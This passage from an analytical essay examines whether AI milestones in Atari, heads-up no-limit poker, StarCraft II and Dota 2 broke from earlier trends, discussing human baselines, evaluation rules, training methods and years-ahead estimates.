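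The later series may even contain a discontinuity. The median was 53 percent in 2013, Rainbow reached 200 percent in 2017 and R2D2 reached 1,936 percent in 2018. R2D2 was about 46 years ahead of the trend if the first two figures are joined by a straight line, and about six years ahead if they are joined by steady percentage growth. Neither result deserves much weight because the 2013 median covers only seven games, but the records after 2013 clearly did not rise at an even pace.

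### The human baseline

"Above human" means above the scores of testers with little practice. Grace (2020) examined this in *Atari early* while checking whether Agent57 had settled an expert forecast. In the 2015 protocol, the professional tester had about two hours to practise each game, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, with the sound off. Grace found higher scores online for a few of the games and concluded that the testers were probably not top-level players.

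In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) measured the gap using world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median record was about 4,400 percent of the tester's score. When they set 100 percent at the world record instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2 percent and it beat the record in only two games. This comparison is harsh on Rainbow, because people set many of those records over several hours, while Rainbow's evaluation stopped after 30 minutes.

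The rules for scoring programs also changed, and this affects a series of records more than the choice of human player does. On easy games such as Atlantis an agent may never die, so a 30-minute limit gives it roughly six times the score of a five-minute limit. The original emulator is also fully predictable, so a program can memorise a winning sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how far evaluation methods had diverged and recommended, among other things, that the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action at random.

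Toromanoff and colleagues rescored Rainbow under those recommendations, and its median against the world records dropped from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. This 1.6-point drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point improvement from DQN to Rainbow under matching conditions, which took several years of research. Anyone who combines scores from different papers in one graph therefore risks mistaking a change in test conditions for a change in performance.

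### Atari research since 2020

Badia and colleagues considered the benchmark unfinished. They noted that Agent57 needed a lot of computation, that MuZero had better average scores and that all existing programs were still far from the best possible play on some games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) similarly argued that a superhuman agent should beat the world records and learn quickly.

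Work since then has concentrated on learning speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* introduced an agent called MEME that scores about 84,000 on Alien after 1 billion frames, 27 times Agent57's score after the same amount of play. Other programs, such as EfficientZero, are designed to learn a game from only 100,000 steps. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, treats the original contest as history, with the 2013 result as a major step and the 2020 agent as the one that succeeded on 57 games. No program can improve on 57 out of 57, so that measure could not show any progress after 2020, even though programs could still get better at the games.

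### Does "start of a trend" fit?

The Breakout calculation suggests that DQN's result had no usable history, but later records continued from its level, with Rainbow, R2D2 and MuZero each setting a higher median score. The later work also builds directly on DQN, since Rainbow is DQN with six additions. Groups outside DeepMind could contribute too. Toromanoff and colleagues, at a French engineering school and a car-parts company, improved on Rainbow using a little over four years of graphics-processor time, spread over several machines.

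It seems fair to credit Naddaf and his colleagues with starting the benchmark and DQN with starting the series of records that people now graph. There is some case for dating the trend to Naddaf's thesis instead, because the linear agents learned, and the 2012 agent improved on its predecessor on most of the seven games. But nobody can calculate a yearly rate from their results, and the later records came from neural networks that learn their own features, which the linear agents did not do.

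A more serious objection is that "trend" suggests a steady rate, which Atari never had. Later records depended on how long each laboratory trained its program and on scoring rules that changed. The 2013 result started a trend in the sense that others kept beating it, but it was not a good baseline for judging whether R2D2 or Agent57 was a surprise. A forecaster in 2014 could have learned from it only that a small professional team with a graphics processor could do much better than linear agents on some games and slightly better on others.

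## Heads-up no-limit poker: a case with more history than it is credited with

Poker is a poor example of a well-funded newcomer succeeding at a neglected game. When DeepMind published its first Atari scores in 2013, programs had been playing no-limit poker against each other in a contest for six years. The two programs that later beat professionals came from groups led by the University of Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University, and both universities had entered the contest in its first year.

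### The game and its unit

In Texas hold'em each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. In the two-player (heads-up) game, one player must put in the "big blind" before each hand and the other a "small blind" half that size. They swap roles after every hand.

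The rules of limit poker fix the size of each bet, which leaves just under 10^14 decision points. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) put the no-limit game at more than 10^160 decision points. That is comparable to Go, but each poker player sees only part of the position.

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, or mbb. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of 1,000 on the big blind and 500 on the small. Professionals consider a margin of 50 mbb sizeable.

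Luck can easily hide a margin of 50 mbb. The published statistics for the 2017 match described below imply that chance would typically shift a player's average by about 40 mbb even over 120,000 hands. With that much noise, an edge of 50 mbb needs roughly 300,000 hands to pass the usual 95 percent significance test.

Organisers reduce the noise by playing each deal twice with the cards swapped. If a human wins 5,000 chips with aces against the program's kings, and the program wins 10,000 with the aces against a second human, the program has probably played better. People remember cards, so this "duplicate" format needs pairs of humans in separate rooms. Another technique, AIVAT, subtracts from each result an estimate of how much came from the cards and the program's own random choices. In DeepStack's match it cut the standard deviation by 85 percent, which is equivalent to playing about 44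 times as many hands.

### From ORAC to a yearly contest

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent review of several fields, calls Michael Caro's ORAC the first serious attempt at a poker program. ORAC played both limit and no-limit. It reportedly beat professional-level opponents in private tests in 1983, then mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Nobody officially documented its performance, so the record series has no score for it.

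Most work over the next two decades was on limit poker. Alberta's Loki (1997) played against several opponents at once and estimated the chance that it held the best hand. The group's Polaris played professionals in a heads-up limit match in 2007, winning one session, tying one and losing two. An improved version won the following year, with three wins, two losses and a tie. In 2015 the group's Cepheus essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em after more than 900 processor-years of computation.

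The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with five teams and only the limit game, according to Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*. It was held at the conference of AAAI, an academic society for artificial intelligence. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group (2006) reported that a hobbyist, Teppo Salonen, came second, ahead of Carnegie Mellon. The 2007 competition added no-limit. AAAI expected 28 teams from ten countries across the two games, and Alberta supplied 34 months of computer time so that programs could play millions of hands. The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) lists twelve people behind Alberta's limit programs alone.

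By 2010 universities held the top places in the no-limit event. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group (2010) listed Carnegie Mellon first in one ranking, ahead of a joint team from Maribor and Ljubljana, and Alberta first in the other, ahead of Auckland. Hobbyists still entered, as did some sellers of commercial poker programs. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the rival Carnegie Mellon team, told Card Player that the commercial entries "turned out to be not very good". The results he was describing were public.

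Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian7 won both no-limit categories in 2014. There was no contest in 2015. In 2016 its successor, Baby Tartanian8, initially placed third in one category because some extra matches had reused the same sequence of cards, but it won both after the organisers corrected the error. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2016), Sandholm and his student Noam Brown computed the program's strategy on the centre's Comet machine. By then the organisers thought the limit events had "stagnated" (*Call for Participation*, 2016), and they were sure of running only the two-player no-limit event and one for a toy game.

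Calling these programs an amateur baseline is therefore unfair. That description reasonably fits part of the 2006 field, but by the 2010s the leading no-limit programs came from research groups that had worked on poker for years and had access to supercomputers. They lacked professional opponents more than resources. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015) admits that his team had no idea what to expect from a match against top humans, because it had tested its programs only against other programs.

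The baseline was still weaker than the contest suggested. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, wrote a simple opponent that is given the probability that the program under test will take each action with each possible hand. It uses these probabilities to infer what the program probably holds, then picks the bet that looks best assuming nobody bets again. The top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb of one another. The simple opponent beat every contest program they tested, including two of those three, by more than 3,000 mbb. Folding every hand would have lost at most a quarter as much. No human opponent sees a program's probabilities, so the figure exaggerates how badly the programs would do at a table, but it shows how far they were from sound play.

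### Regret minimisation and the cost of rounding

The best of these programs used counterfactual regret minimisation, a way of learning from self-play. At each decision, the program works out what every available action would have earned. An action's regret is the running total of how much more it would have earned than the program's average play. Next time, the program chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret.

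Suppose a program faces a bet. Its regrets all start at zero, so it gives each action the same probability. Outcomes are in big blinds.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, hand 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Outcome, hand 1 | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| Total regret | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Probability, hand 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Outcome, hand 2 | −1 | −4 | −10 |
| Total regret | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Probability, hand 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

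The average outcome of hand 1 is +2, so raising gains 3 points of regret and folding loses 3. Raising is now the only action with positive regret, so the program raises every time. In hand 2 the opponent has strong cards and the raise loses 10. Folding would have done 9 better and calling 6 better, which brings the regret totals to 6 for folding, 6 for calling and 3 for raising. The program doesn't have the information to distinguish situations like hand 1 from those like hand 2, so it has to find one mixture of actions that does well across both.

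The opponent is learning in the same way, so a program that always raises with weak cards soon meets an opponent that always calls. After enough hands, the average of all the strategies the program has used comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game like this one, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose to anyone on average.

Heads-up no-limit poker has 10^160 decision points, too many for any computer to solve, so the contest programs solved a smaller game of around 10^14 that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program rounded it. For example, if an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500 and the nearest options were no bet and a quarter of the pot, Carnegie Mellon's 2015 program, Claudico, treated the bet as no bet one time in six.

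These errors add up during a hand. Ganzfried describes a hand in which Claudico acted as if it had put in about 7,000 chips when it had put in almost 10,000. It folded with about a 33 percent chance of winning against its opponent's cards, although it needed only about 25 percent to justify calling. Professionals who knew about the rounding could choose bet sizes that caused such mistakes.

### Solving the current position during play

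Alberta and its Czech partners avoided the rounding by having DeepStack compute its strategy afresh at every decision. To do so, it needs to store only two lists. One gives the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far. The other gives how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand they might hold. DeepStack uses regret minimisation to find a strategy for the rest of the hand that gives the opponent no more than those amounts. It plays one action, discards the strategy and starts again at its next turn.

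Early in a hand, solving to the end would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond that point. Its makers trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations that they had already solved. With these shortcuts, it solves a position in under five seconds on a single graphics card.

Carnegie Mellon's Libratus uses a precomputed "blueprint" strategy for the first two betting rounds, then solves the rest of the hand in more detail from the third. In this new calculation, the opponent can either play on or take the blueprint's estimate of what their hand is worth, so the solver must find a strategy that makes playing on no better for them, whatever they hold. If the opponent makes a bet that the calculation left out, Libratus solves again with that exact bet included. In a small version of poker, this cut the most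 that a perfect opponent could win from 1,465 mbb to 119. Each night of its match against humans, Libratus also worked out responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and its blueprint handled poorly.

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm tested how much each part of Libratus contributed by playing versions of it against Baby Tartanian8. The raw blueprint lost by 8 ± 15 mbb. With some clean-up of its unlikely actions, it won by 18 ± 21 mbb, and with fresh solving during play, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb. The team had deliberately kept the blueprint coarse in the later rounds, where Libratus wasn't going to use it, so the test is a little unfair to the older approach. Even so, it suggests that most of the improvement came from solving during play.

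### Three matches against professionals

| | Claudico | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April–May 2015 | November–December 2016 | January 2017 |
| Opponents | 4 leading specialists | 33 professionals from 17 countries | 4 leading specialists |
| Hands | 80,000 | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Program's margin, mbb | −92 | +492 | +147 |
| Significance | passes at 90%, fails at 95% | more than 4 standard deviations from zero | P = 0.0002 |

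Carnegie Mellon told reporters that Claudico's loss was too small to be statistically significant, and Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* called the match a statistical draw. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, thinks the humans won fairly decisively. They finished 732,713 chips ahead. According to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon's Poker-Playing AI Loses Tournament* (2015), Bjorn Li won 529,033 of those chips, while Jason Les finished behind the program. Claudico was probably weaker by about 92 mbb, with a lot of uncertainty. Treating the match as a draw would reduce the estimate of the later improvement from 239 mbb to 147.

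DeepStack's margin is the largest, but its opponents were probably the weakest. Brown and Sandholm, who had built the rival program, point out that these professionals didn't specialise in heads-up no-limit. DeepStack's results also call for caution because only 11 of the 33 players completed the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and only the top three finishers won prizes. DeepStack beat the 11 who finished by about 394 mbb on average, but it beat the best of them by only 70 mbb, which could have been luck. Its overall win is clear, with a margin under AIVAT of 486 mbb, more than 20 standard deviations from zero.

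Claudico and Libratus are easier to compare, because the same laboratory built both and Les and Dong Kim played against both. In 2017 Libratus beat each of its four human opponents. Most of the $200,000 prize pool depended on how they did relative to one another, so all four had a financial reason to play well.

### Counting the years

AI Impacts' rule requires two earlier records, but Claudico's is the only score against no-limit professionals before DeepStack's, which would be the second point in the series. Libratus wouldn't count as a record, because its score of 147 is lower than DeepStack's 492.

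One could invent an earlier point. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb against anybody, so suppose that this was the record either when no-limit programs began competing in 2007 or when ORAC played in public in 1984. A straight line from there to Claudico gives these results:

| Assumed date of the −750 score | DeepStack, years ahead | Libratus, years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 1984 | 26 | 9.5 |

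DeepStack is either an ordinary improvement or a clear discontinuity by the ten-year standard, depending on which date is used. Neither date corresponds to a real score, and the opponents differ between matches, so these figures are very weak evidence of how fast programs were improving.

Worst-case losses give a slightly better series, because the same simple opponent tested several programs. It won 5,062 mbb from Alberta's 2013 contest entry and 3,302 from the better of the two 2016 entries it faced, an improvement of about 590 a year. It lost to DeepStack, which put DeepStack about five years ahead of a straight-line trend. But the test gives only a minimum for each program's worst-case loss, so DeepStack's true figure could be well above zero. A program that always folds would have lost 750 in any year, less than every contest entry. On a strict reading, then, the record had not improved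 since the contest began, and the prior rate of progress was zero.

The contest's past programs are available to entrants for testing, so someone could construct a real history by playing each year's no-limit winner against the next and measuring the gains. AI Impacts made the same kind of substitution when it used naval ships to judge the *Great Eastern*. The last gain in the series would be Libratus's 63 mbb win over the 2016 champion. That champion had beaten its two closest rivals by 12 and 24 mbb, so Libratus looks like an unusually large step, but nobody can say how large without the gains from earlier years.

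### Discontinuity or an academic trend

The best argument for a discontinuity is that solving positions during play removed a weakness that older programs could only reduce. A few weeks before DeepStack's results appeared, Lisý and Bowling wrote that getting close to equilibrium would probably take a "substantial paradigm shift". But they were also two of DeepStack's ten authors, so they were in a good position to know about its results when they wrote this.

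Other evidence favours fast progress along an existing trend. Two groups independently developed similar methods and beat professionals within about two months of each other, which is more likely when a field is close to a result than when one team makes a leap. Alberta researchers had published a safe way to re-solve part of a poker game in 2014. Claudico already recomputed its play in the last betting round, which Doug Polk, one of its opponents, thought was the strongest part of its game. Progress in limit poker had been similar, with programs losing narrowly to professionals in 2007 and beating them in 2008.

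The contest's rules also kept the earlier record low. Entries had to fit within 200 gigabytes, and Sandholm said the processing limit ruled out sophisticated computation during play, which Libratus relied on. His team therefore knew how to build a stronger program than it was allowed to enter. Part of Libratus's margin over Baby Tartanian8 comes from removing those limits, including by using the Bridges supercomputer during the match.

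The amount of computing used for each program matters for the same reason. Claudico's strategy took several months to compute on 961 processor cores, or at least 240 core-years if "several" means three or more. No hobbyist could match that, but computing on this scale had been available to academic groups for years, and Alberta had already used several times as much on limit poker.

Fast progress on an academic trend seems the better description, although nobody has measured the trend's rate. DeepStack and Libratus may have been several years ahead of it, and a proper replay of the old contest programs could show that they were more than ten years ahead. "Start of a trend" fits poorly because the human matches didn't continue in the same form. Carnegie Mellon and Facebook moved on to six-player poker, where their program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019. The contest was short of money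 by 2017. That year its chair apologised for late results in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh 2017) and could not say when the server for testing new programs would be back.

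## StarCraft II and Dota 2: one large project each against scripted opponents

Poker programs had competed in open contests for a decade before they beat professionals. StarCraft II and Dota 2 come closer to Benchmark B. In both games, the earlier opponents were mostly scripted bots, which follow hand-written rules. For each game, one company then built one very large learning system, beat professionals with it and ended the project.

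### StarCraft before AlphaStar

The original StarCraft, released in 1998, had a built-in computer opponent that could see things a player couldn't. Since 2009 programmers have been able to connect their own bots to the game's *Brood War* version. *Automatic Observer Script for StarCraft* (Persson Mattsson, Vajda and Čertický, 2015) describes the competitions held from 2010, including some at research conferences and a year-round one for students.

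These contests were active, and their standard kept rising. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) describes a bot called LastOrder, which learned when to make large decisions such as what to build. It won 83 percent of 8,000 games against the 28 bots from one conference's 2017 contest. It came 11th of 25 in the 2018 contest, partly because it had trained against only four bots playing Terran, one of the game's three races, and then faced new ones.

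Bots did far worse against people. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues wrote in *StarCraft II* (2017) that, after seven years of contests, even amateurs could beat the best bots. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), Korzekwa thinks a bot could probably beat a beginner without cheating from 1998, so he counts about 21 years from beginner to professional level. He bases the 1998 date on private conversations with people who write bots.

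That 2017 paper introduced a learning environment for the sequel, StarCraft II. Its 25 authors came from DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard. The game has ten levels of built-in opponent, and the strongest three cheat by getting extra resources or seeing hidden parts of the map. To show how hard the game was, the team trained three kinds of neural network against the easiest level. They trained each kind 100 times with different settings, for 600 million steps per run, or about seven years of play at normal online speed.

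No network won a game. The most successful one learned to lift its Terran buildings and fly them out of reach until the 30-minute limit produced a draw. Networks rewarded for the running score mostly left their workers mining and built nothing. The networks did better on seven small exercises, such as collecting minerals, where they reached roughly a novice's level. The team knew of no earlier attempt to learn a full game of this type from start to finish, so these results were a first test of standard programs, run by the benchmark's makers.

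Thirteen months later, *TStarBots* (2018) presented two agents from the Chinese company Tencent. One chose among bundled actions and left the details to hand-written rules, and it consistently beat every built-in level, including the three that cheat. In an informal test, the agents also won some games against players in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, the fourth and fifth of the game's seven. All these games were on one map, with both sides playing the Zerg race. Another project, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), also worked on the full game, with less computing power.

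StarCraft II had benchmark results before DeepMind's AlphaStar, but they went back only a year, and the first came from DeepMind itself.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people by predicting the next action in recordings of human games that Blizzard had released. The network takes in a list of the visible units and their properties and outputs an action, which specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to observe the game again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that this agent beat the strongest non-cheating built-in opponent in 95 percent of games before it had learned anything from winning or losing.

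Reinforcement learning came next. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent trained by plain self-play, always against its latest self, may learn B to beat A, then C to beat B, then return to A. To prevent this, DeepMind trained a league of agents that played one another.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the league's final form in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Three main agents, one per race, played against every agent that had ever been in the league, most often those that still beat them. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. If a main agent neglected its early defence, for example, an exploiter could learn a fast attack and keep winning with it until the main agent learned to defend. Six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses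 shared by the whole league. DeepMind reset the exploiters from time to time so that they would look for new weaknesses.

In smaller-scale tests, DeepMind measured what each part contributed, using a rating on which a bot that never acts scores 0, the easiest built-in opponent 418 and the strongest non-cheating one 603.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human games | 149 |
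| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning that stays close to human play | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 |

The first row shows the same failure as in 2017. An agent learning only by trial and error would need thousands of correct actions in a row before, say, an air force became useful, and it almost never finds such a sequence by chance. This is fairly good evidence of a real threshold, because DeepMind reported the failed version as well as the one that worked. But the barrier was a lack of knowledge about how people play, and anyone could overcome it by using Blizzard's recordings. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) likewise stresses that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, only when training started from human games.

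### AlphaStar's matches and the dispute over fairness

AlphaStar played in public or semi-public conditions three times, each under different rules.

| | December 2018 | January 2019 | Later in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Two professionals, TLO and MaNa | MaNa | Anonymous players on the official online ladder |
| What the program saw | All visible units at once | Only what was on its screen | Only what was on its screen |
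| Races and maps | Protoss against Protoss, one map | Protoss against Protoss | All three races, maps chosen by the ladder |
| Training after imitation | Up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
| Result | Won 10–0 | Lost the only game | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

TLO (Dario Wünsch) normally plays Zerg, and Protoss was his second race. MaNa (Grzegorz Komincz) was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind kept the ten wins private until 24 January 2019, when MaNa also played the live game. Newcomb (2019) reported in *Have Hope, Humanity* that the professionals won one of the 11 games.

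Players then objected to how AlphaStar saw and controlled the game. In December it read the state of every visible unit directly from the game engine, while a human has to move a camera around the map to see them. In 2017, DeepMind researchers had called this interface "cheating" for comparisons with people.

The other complaint was about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Five days later it clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Averages are not very informative here, because a battle may be decided in a few seconds when one side can give each unit its own precise order.

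Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the complaint that AlphaStar won by controlling its units faster and more accurately than any human could. He thought the complaint was mostly correct, although he found the comparison harder than it looks. A commenter on the piece disagreed, arguing that people's hands are fast enough and that human players are limited by the time they need to work out what to do.

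Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost as soon as it could no longer see the zoomed-out map. That loss doesn't settle the matter, because the version that lost was also a prototype with half as much training. In its internal ratings, DeepMind found a camera version almost as strong as the original, and it concluded that better decisions had won the December matches. Its later tests were mixed. Imitation agents beat the strongest non-cheating built-in opponent in 96 percent of games without a camera and 87 percent with one, so the camera did make them weaker. Tightening the limit on actions made AlphaStar much weaker, but loosening it also made it weaker, possibly because the agent then spent its training perfecting small fights.

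The ladder games resolved most of the objections. DeepMind (2019) worked out stricter limits on the rate of actions with TLO, who is also an author of the final paper, so his approval of them was not entirely independent. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and reached final ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all in Grandmaster. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, this was within the top 0.15 percent of about 90,000 players in Europe, or roughly the top 135.

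These results are weaker than the December ones in another respect. Being among the top 135 players in one region doesn't establish that AlphaStar could beat the very best professionals. Ladder opponents also rarely meet the same account often enough to learn its habits, and Vinyals and colleagues say that their test did not measure how the program would hold up under repeated play. So AlphaStar beat leading professionals under generous conditions and nearly everyone else under strict ones. A record series needs a single set of rules, and AlphaStar contributes only one main result under either set.

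### How OpenAI trained OpenAI Five

Dota 2 had even less prior work. The game comes with a scripting interface for writing bots, but *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) cites no earlier Dota 2 program as a rival. For comparison, Berner and colleagues wrote their own scripted bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs. OpenAI had also built a program for a one-against-one version of the game, and visitors to The International, the Dota 2 world championship, played against it in 2017. Sixteen people worked on that program's training system, so the smaller game had already received a serious effort before work on the full game began.

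In the full game each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. OpenAI Five runs five copies of the same network, one per hero. Each copy reads about 16,000 numbers describing what its team can see and chooses an action 7.5 times a second, or around 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Each copy also has a memory, so an enemy it saw a minute ago can still affect its choice even if that enemy is now hidden.

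OpenAI Five learned without imitating human games. Winning is worth 5 points per hero, but a program that plays randomly would learn very little from a single signal after 45 minutes. OpenAI therefore also gave small rewards for things that players generally agree are good, such as collecting gold or destroying a tower, and subtracted the average of what the enemy heroes earned. A setting called team spirit controls how much heroes share:

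hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 2 points and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 0.4. When τ, the weight on the team average, is 0.3, the hero receives 1.52 points and each teammate receives 0.12. A low τ works better early in training because it makes it easier to learn which of a hero's actions earned its reward. OpenAI raised τ later so that heroes would make sacrifices for the team.

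The program played against its latest version in 80 percent of its practice games and against older versions in the rest. The older versions were mainly ones that could still beat it, so that it didn't forget how to handle them. OpenAI ran the games on 80,000 to 172,800 processors and trained the network on up to 1,536 graphics cards. The main training run started on 30 June 2018 and lasted ten months.

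Restarting training from scratch whenever the game or the network changed would have been too expensive, so the team used a technique it called surgery. When engineers added a new input, for example, they set its connections to zero, so that the network played exactly as before and could learn to use the new information. The team performed surgery more than twenty times.

### OpenAI Five's matches

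| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI's own players and an audience team | 4–0 |
| 5 August 2018 | A team of commentators | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans, at The International | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4–0 |
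| February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

The conditions became less restrictive over the year. In June both teams had to use the same heroes, and until mid-August each team had several couriers (units that fetch items from the shop) instead of the usual one. But against OG the program still supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed a few items that let a player control several units. The program followed hand-written rules to choose which items to buy.

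The small pool of heroes also helped the program before play began. Two teams of five can be drawn from 17 heroes in 4,900,896 ways, so OpenAI computed the program's chance of winning with every line-up in advance and used the results to choose its heroes. With all 117 heroes there would be around 20 quadrillion line-ups. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 53 to 65 percent after the humans' first pick. Still, the restriction may not have hidden a fundamental weakness, because in short experiments training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than with 17. OpenAI tested only the early stage of learning, however.

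As with AlphaStar, the interface differed somewhat from a human player's. The program received all the visible information at once, while a person has to click on units to check them. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 typical of people.

After the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the humans abandoned, often after they disliked the hero selection. Excluding those games, it won 99 percent. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

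### Gradual progress that only the team could see

OpenAI measured the program throughout training with TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses against reference agents. Random play rates 0, and an agent rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80 percent of their games. OpenAI's scripted bot rated about 105, and the version of the program that beat OG rated 254. That difference is about 18 steps of 8.3 points, so 17 intermediate versions could fit between the two, each beating the one before it in about 80 percent of games.

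OpenAI rated successive versions of OpenAI Five and published a curve of the ratings against training compute, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 calculations a second. OpenAI Five had used about 770 of these units when it played OG. The curve climbs quickly to a rating of 200 and then more slowly. It bends upwards at around 600 units, which the researchers attribute partly to a new game version and a new action introduced at about that time. They rated every version of OpenAI Five on the final version of the game, which puts the older ones at a disadvantage.

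A second run gives a cleaner picture. To check its methods, OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from nothing in the final environment.

| Day of training | Rating | Points gained per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 13 | 210 | 16 |
| 20 | 232 | 3 |
| 33 | 245 | 1 |
| 42 | 258 | 1.4 |

Rerun must have passed the scripted bot within the first two weeks. Its rating then rose by smaller and smaller amounts for most of the run, with no sudden jump near professional level. AlphaStar's training looked similar. DeepMind estimated its ladder rating at about 3,000 after imitation learning, roughly 5,500 when it played TLO and near 7,000 when it played MaNa about five days later.

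The public saw much less of this. It saw OpenAI beat the commentators, lose twice at The International and, eight months later, defeat the world champions, OG. Between those losses and the win over OG, OpenAI also won every game in three private series against professional teams. An outsider who knew about those series would have found the OG result much less surprising.

If OpenAI had published Rerun's rating every week, the record would have risen in small steps, and the years-ahead calculation would have found no discontinuity after the first few entries. The same program would look like an enormous jump if OpenAI had published only the results for the scripted bot and the match against OG.

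The jump is still real, but whether the word is appropriate depends on why somebody is asking. AI Impacts worries about one party gaining a decisive advantage, and for that purpose the public record is the right one to use, because rivals can react only to what they know. A ten-month climb they can't see is sudden to them. The project's internal curve is more relevant to whether a learning system's ability leaps at some point in training, and in Dota 2 that curve was smooth.

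OpenAI's experiments also suggest that a larger compute budget mainly made training faster. Eight times as much data per training step made early learning about 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI estimated that matching Rerun's result with the smaller amount would have taken five months instead of two, and probably longer. A team with an eighth of the hardware could perhaps have reached a professional level within a year if it already had the finished software. Getting the software right took most of the resources. The original run used about five times as much compute as Rerun, which beat it in 98 percent of games.

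### Counting the years in StarCraft

Dota 2 has no sensible baseline. The only earlier five-against-five score is from OpenAI's own scripted bot, and the paper gives no date for that score, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress.

The history of AI in StarCraft can be traced either with StarCraft II alone, starting from the 2017 agents that never won, or with the *Brood War* bots as a stand-in. If the online leagues are treated as a scale from 1 (Bronze) to 7 (Grandmaster), AlphaStar gets a 7 for December 2018.

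| Earlier points | AlphaStar, years ahead |
|---|---|
| StarCraft II: Bronze in August 2017, Platinum in September 2018 | 0.8 |
| StarCraft II: Bronze in August 2017, Diamond in September 2018 | 0.3 |
| *Brood War*: Bronze in 1998, Gold in 2017 | about 36 |
| *Brood War*: Bronze in 1998, Diamond in 2017 | about 8 |

By the first two rows, AlphaStar was slightly early, and by the other two it was either a clear discontinuity or a near miss. All the inputs are uncertain. The leagues are not equal steps in skill. Bronze is a generous rating for the 2017 agents, and if they were weaker than that, earlier progress was even faster. The 2018 figure comes from a handful of informal games, and nobody placed *Brood War* bots on this scale.

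The two histories also reflect different kinds of work. Hobbyists, students and small research groups wrote most of the *Brood War* bots, largely by hand. The StarCraft II figures from 2017 and 2018 are results that company researchers got with neural networks in their first year on the game. A fast trend over 13 months may only reflect how little anyone had tried before, and the third-point rule exists to stop researchers from trusting such a trend. The *Brood War* baseline has the advantage of covering 19 years, but a fair test would need ratings for the yearly contest winners against humans.

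### After the projects ended

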